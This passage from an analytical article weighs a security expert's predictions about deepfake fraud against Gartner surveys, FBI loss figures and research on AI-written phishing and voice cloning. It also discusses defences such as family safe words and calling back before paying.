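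Some of the warning signs on the guide's list will also appear in honest people's videos. Many genuine applicants, for example, blur their backgrounds to hide an untidy room. The podcast's host, Graham Cluley, told Moore that employers might start rejecting real candidates because of an unfamiliar accent, poor lighting or a cheap webcam.

Moore replied that he would meet applicants in person at that point, though he was happy to hold the first or even second interview online. That is a fair answer for applicants who get that far, but an employer with 262 of them can reject one who looked slightly odd on the first call and never think about it again. A bad webcam also sets off the "spider senses" that Moore had just praised for telling people something might be wrong. His advice protects genuine applicants best if the employer meets every finalist, including those who looked normal on screen.

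## How fast does he think the threat is growing, and who is most exposed?

Moore has been predicting a rise in deepfake fraud since at least 2021, when he commented on the bank theft in the UAE. He has rarely said how fast it would come or given figures, so his forecasts are hard to assess, though some have proved more accurate than others.

### What he predicted, and when

Information Age made the boldest version of this claim in the headline of its interview with Moore, calling deepfakes "the next weapon in cybercrime." The interview is undated, but it probably appeared between mid-2021 and mid-2022, because it gives the average cost of a data breach as $4.2 million, roughly IBM's estimate for 2021.

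Moore's own wording was milder. He expected "the rise of deepfake messages using audio or video" and asked readers to imagine a video call from their boss. At that point, the best-known frauds of this kind had all been phone calls. About two years later, criminals used a fake video meeting against Arup, so he was right that video would be used, although he didn't say when or how often.

Another of his predictions in that interview has held up less well. When the interviewer suggested that companies were in an unwinnable war, Moore agreed that it would never end but said "the battles will become easier and not so huge", because firms improve their security after an attack, much as people do after a burglary. Losses reported to the FBI then tripled, from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Moore may only have meant that a firm copes better with a second attack, which could still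 be true.

In autumn 2024 Moore told ThinkBusiness that this was the era of "next-level" phishing. He inferred from the number of victims that the problem was growing, and mentioned free tools on the dark web and young people learning to use them. In May 2026 he told Smashing Security that face swaps had looked fake a couple of years earlier but had now got him through live interviews. He thought the problem was "probably expanding". When Cluley asked which new AI scam worried him most for 2026, he talked about phone calls and meeting people instead of naming one.

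Remarks like these conflate three claims: that the tools are getting better, that criminals are using them more, and that victims are losing more money. The evidence that the tools are getting better is much stronger than the evidence for the other two claims.

### The tools have improved

Moore is well placed to judge how fast the threat is growing because he kept trying the same trick with newer software. In 2023 he sent Sally a recorded voice message. By early 2026 he could hold a live job interview with a different face and voice.

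Others describe the same trend. *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026) reports that Jessica Barker, co-founder of the security consultancy Cygenta, said 12 seconds of audio, or even five, can be enough for a very convincing voice clone. Barker also said that attackers use voice clones more than deepfake video, which they tend to save for valuable targets. That supports Moore's 2021 comments about audio better than it supports the Information Age headline.

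### Are there more attacks?

Journalists most often quote a figure from Gartner, a research and advisory company, which surveyed 297 senior security leaders between March and May 2026. *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 41% knew of at least one incident in the previous 12 months in which someone used a deepfake on an audio call with an employee, and 36% knew of one on a video call.

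Despite that headline, the survey doesn't show a rise. Gartner had asked 302 security leaders about deepfakes in the same months of 2025, and its *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) puts the share of organisations affected at 43% for audio and 37% for video. With about 300 people in each survey, a difference of one or two points is too small to show a change, so the share was roughly flat.

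The 62% figure that Gartner (2025) announced that September included attacks on automated processes, such as the software that checks a customer's face or voice, as well as attacks on employees. It would therefore also be a mistake to conclude that attacks have fallen since then.

The number of attacks could still be growing, since an organisation that received one fake call counts the same as one that received fifty. The answers also depend on someone noticing the deepfake and telling the security chief, and on the chief correctly identifying it as one. The figures therefore miss calls that employees never realised were fake, and may include calls from human mimics. They also leave out most very small firms, which have no security chief to ask.

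Ordinary methods remain more common. In the same 2026 survey, 79% of security chiefs had seen at least one incident of email phishing or related email fraud, and 58% had encountered fake voice calls or malicious texts, with or without AI (Kobie, 2026, *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*).

### Are victims losing more?

The FBI published its first total for AI-related losses in April 2026, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Victims filed 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025 and reported losing $893 million. There is no earlier total to compare, so these figures can't show whether losses are growing.

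The figure isn't quite a measure of AI fraud either, because the FBI applies the label "AI related" to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence. That could include someone who invested in a fake AI trading program that used no AI. The figure leaves out anyone who mistook a voice clone for a real person. The FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

The FBI's breakdown of AI complaints by type of crime also leaves out nearly 8,900 complaints and $95 million in losses. The listed complaints add up to about 13,500, with losses of $799 million, and the FBI gives no reason for the gap next to the list.

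Very little of the money was lost to fake executives. Investment scams account for $632 million of it. Business email compromise accounts for $30 million, from 135 complaints, which is not much more than Arup alone lost in a week. The FBI uses this category for payment scams against businesses and people who often send wire transfers, and it includes CEO fraud, fake invoices and other tricks.

The $30 million figure is probably far too low. US prosecutors have since charged three people over a single deepfake scheme worth $129 million, although some of that money may come from other years or countries. A company that discovers it paid a fake chief executive may also never learn how the criminals produced the voice.

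The FBI's older categories at least allow comparison over time, although they mix frauds that used AI with frauds that didn't:

| Type of crime | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 24,768 | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Investment fraud | 39,570 | 72,984 | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 32,424 | $394 million | $798 million |
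| Phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 191,561 | $19 million | $216 million |
| SIM swap | 1,075 | 971 | $49 million | $17 million |

Losses to business email compromise rose by only 3% in two years, while all losses reported to the FBI rose by about two thirds. If deepfakes were transforming CEO fraud, business email compromise losses should be rising faster than they have so far. Better controls at banks and companies might have reduced these losses if AI hadn't offset their effect. But the figures don't show rapid growth in the type of fraud Moore talks about most.

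Impersonation of officials grew much faster. SIM swaps, which Moore used on Paul in 2021 and again on Harry, became a little rarer and much less costly.

### What AI changes in phishing

Phishing emails used to be recognizable by their bad grammar and vague greetings. Chatbots fix the grammar in any language and can adapt a message to its recipient. WeLiveSecurity's *The devil is still in the email* (2026), by Tomáš Foltýn, explains that AI has greatly reduced the time needed to research many targets and find the right tone for each. Some criminals also use it to chat with a victim for a while before asking for anything. Criminals used to put in this much work only for rich targets.

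Speaking to ThinkBusiness, Moore emphasised criminals' research more than their language. He said they were "really doing their homework on a company" and could then "really hone in" on individuals. He thinks people are slow to accept this, saying that "even if they know about it", they "don't necessarily believe it".

An experiment supports his point about researching targets. Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in an email. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, and emails that human experts had tailored to each person got 54%. An AI system that looked people up online and wrote the emails by itself also got 54%, and 56% with some human help.

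With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54% and 56% means nothing, but the gap between those figures and 12% is too large to be chance. The AI was only as persuasive as a skilled person, but it needed hardly any human labour, which matters if a criminal wants to write to ten thousand people. The researchers counted clicks, however, and someone who clicks on a link might still refuse to type in a password or send money.

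This effect is harder to find in crime figures. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by a third between 2023 and 2025 while losses grew more than elevenfold, which looks like fewer but better attacks, but the trend in losses may not be real. Over the same period, phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064 even as the total fell, which suggests that the FBI changed how it sorts or records these complaints.

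Some of the newest tricks don't need good writing. About one in nine of the phishing emails that ESET's products detected in the first half of 2026 used a QR code, which moves the victim from a protected work computer to a phone. Criminals also combine channels, and Page cites Verizon's finding that fake text messages followed by voice calls succeeded 40% more often than traditional email phishing. This fits Moore's test on Sally, who got a voice message in a chat she already trusted.

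### When the call is about a relative

Moore's interviews are mostly about companies. ESET's detailed advice on family emergency scams comes from another of its writers, Phil Muncaster, in WeLiveSecurity's *Safe word* (2026).

Muncaster describes a version in which the criminals pretend to have kidnapped a relative. They clone the relative's voice from a few seconds of speech on social media and may call when that person is abroad and hard to reach. They play the cloned voice only in short bursts, mixed with sobbing and background noise. The victim recognises the voice, panics and has no chance for a normal conversation. Because the bursts are short, the clone doesn't have to be very good. The fake finance chief's hurried exit from the Arup meeting worked in much the same way.

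People are bad at telling cloned voices from real ones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked listeners whether two recordings came from the same speaker. When a real voice was paired with its clone, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or artificial, they recognized the artificial ones only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. The listeners didn't know the speakers, and a mother would probably do better with her own son's voice. But the listeners were also calm, and a mother who hears her son crying on the phone may be too upset to judge well.

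Recorded losses are small compared with other frauds. Victims reported $5 million to the FBI for 2025, less than 1% of its AI-related total. Many victims are probably too ashamed to report the crime, or don't suspect that AI was involved. Criminals used human actors for this scam long before voice clones existed, and a stranger sobbing on a bad line can still convince someone that he is their grandson.

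Surveys give far larger numbers for attempted scams. Muncaster cites a survey by Hiya, a company that sells call protection, in which one in four Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year. Illingworth (2026), in *How to Protect Your Family From Deepfakes*, says 28% of British adults have already been targeted. Neither figure is a reliable count, because people who answer a call usually can't find out whether the voice was real. In the Hiya survey, 24% said they couldn't tell the difference.

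A family safe word avoids this problem because nobody has to judge the voice. Relatives agree in advance on an unusual word that doesn't appear on social media, and ask for it if a call seems wrong. A stranger with a few seconds of copied speech almost certainly won't know the word, but a relative could be tricked into revealing it, so Muncaster's claim that a scammer "would have no way of finding out" is a little too confident.

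The larger weakness is that a terrified person has to remember to ask. The criminal can also have an excuse ready, such as the relative being too badly hurt to talk. As a backup, Muncaster suggests hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number, or writing to an existing family group. This needs no preparation, but it fails if the relative doesn't answer, which is one reason criminals like to call when someone is travelling. A family would do well to agree on both.

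### The people Moore worries about

Moore most often names people who can make payments, such as the finance chief in his ThinkBusiness example. The FBI's figures partly support this. Losses in the 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise averaged about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all such complaints. But victims may be more likely to investigate and mention AI when they have lost a lot, so AI didn't necessarily cause the larger losses.

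Moore told Information Age that companies are most vulnerable when new staff arrive, because newcomers want to please and may get a text on their first day from someone posing as the boss. He therefore wants security training to begin before they start work. This is sensible and follows from the Hong Kong case, in which a clerk obeyed a distant superior. New employees don't yet know how the boss talks or what the boss would never ask for.

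His concern about recruiters came later, with his own fake job applications. Crime figures are nearly useless for checking this concern. The FBI defines employment fraud as a crime against people who think they have been hired, which excludes employers that hire impostors. Its section on AI describes fake applicants but says they don't seem to cause large direct losses, because they usually want access to a company's network. Moore also said on the podcast that HR departments are so busy that they cut corners. When he posed as an applicant, one employer had an AI avatar give him the half-hour introductory call.

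Moore thinks small and medium-sized firms are especially at risk because they lack security teams and money. They probably find it harder to recover from a theft, but it's less clear that they are easier to fool with a deepfake. Arup, WPP and Ferrari were all large targets, but reporters are more interested in famous companies, and Gartner's respondents tend to work for organisations big enough to employ a security chief. In an office of ten people, everyone knows the boss and can often walk over and ask. Sally worked closely with Harry and still paid, but he was on an island, so she couldn't ask him in person.

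He also warns people who publish recordings of their voices, such as chief executives who make promotional videos. They risk being impersonated, but someone else usually loses the money. Illingworth describes how scammers added a synthetic voice to real footage of Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, to advertise a fake trading platform. According to Australia's financial regulator, scams using Albanese and ten other often-impersonated public figures account for reported losses of A$7.4 million. Advice to post less doesn't help Albanese or the people who trust him, because he can hardly stop speaking in public.

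The advertisement also points to the biggest difference between Moore's list and the data. About 70% of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI came from investment scams, in which criminals use AI to run thousands of different conversations or to fake celebrity endorsements. The victims are mostly people using their own savings. People over 60 reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39%, which is close to their 37% share of all losses. Moore talks mainly to and about businesses, so the data doesn't contradict him, but someone who relied on his interviews would get the wrong idea of who loses most.

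### Does awareness protect people?

In almost every interview, Moore talks about people who don't know what the technology can do. He told ThinkBusiness that there was "little or nothing that can be done about that now except education and awareness", because very little software could identify a cloned voice. On the podcast in 2026, he was still saying that many people hadn't heard what the technology could do.

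Knowing about deepfakes must help somewhat, since a person who has never heard of voice cloning has no reason to doubt a familiar voice or agree on a safe word. But Moore says that people who know about the technology still don't believe it will happen to them, so telling them about it again may achieve little. The chief executive in Dorset, for example, filled in the form even though he knew Moore would target him.

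Udinmwen (2026), in *'Simply being aware is no longer sufficient protection'*, reports that security experts take the opposite view and that more than half of UK scam victims paid within 30 minutes. The article is connected with the security company Kaspersky, which has a commercial interest in such figures, much like ESET. If the figure is roughly right, many victims have little time to remember a warning, and a fixed rule to ring back before paying would help them more than another talk about deepfakes.
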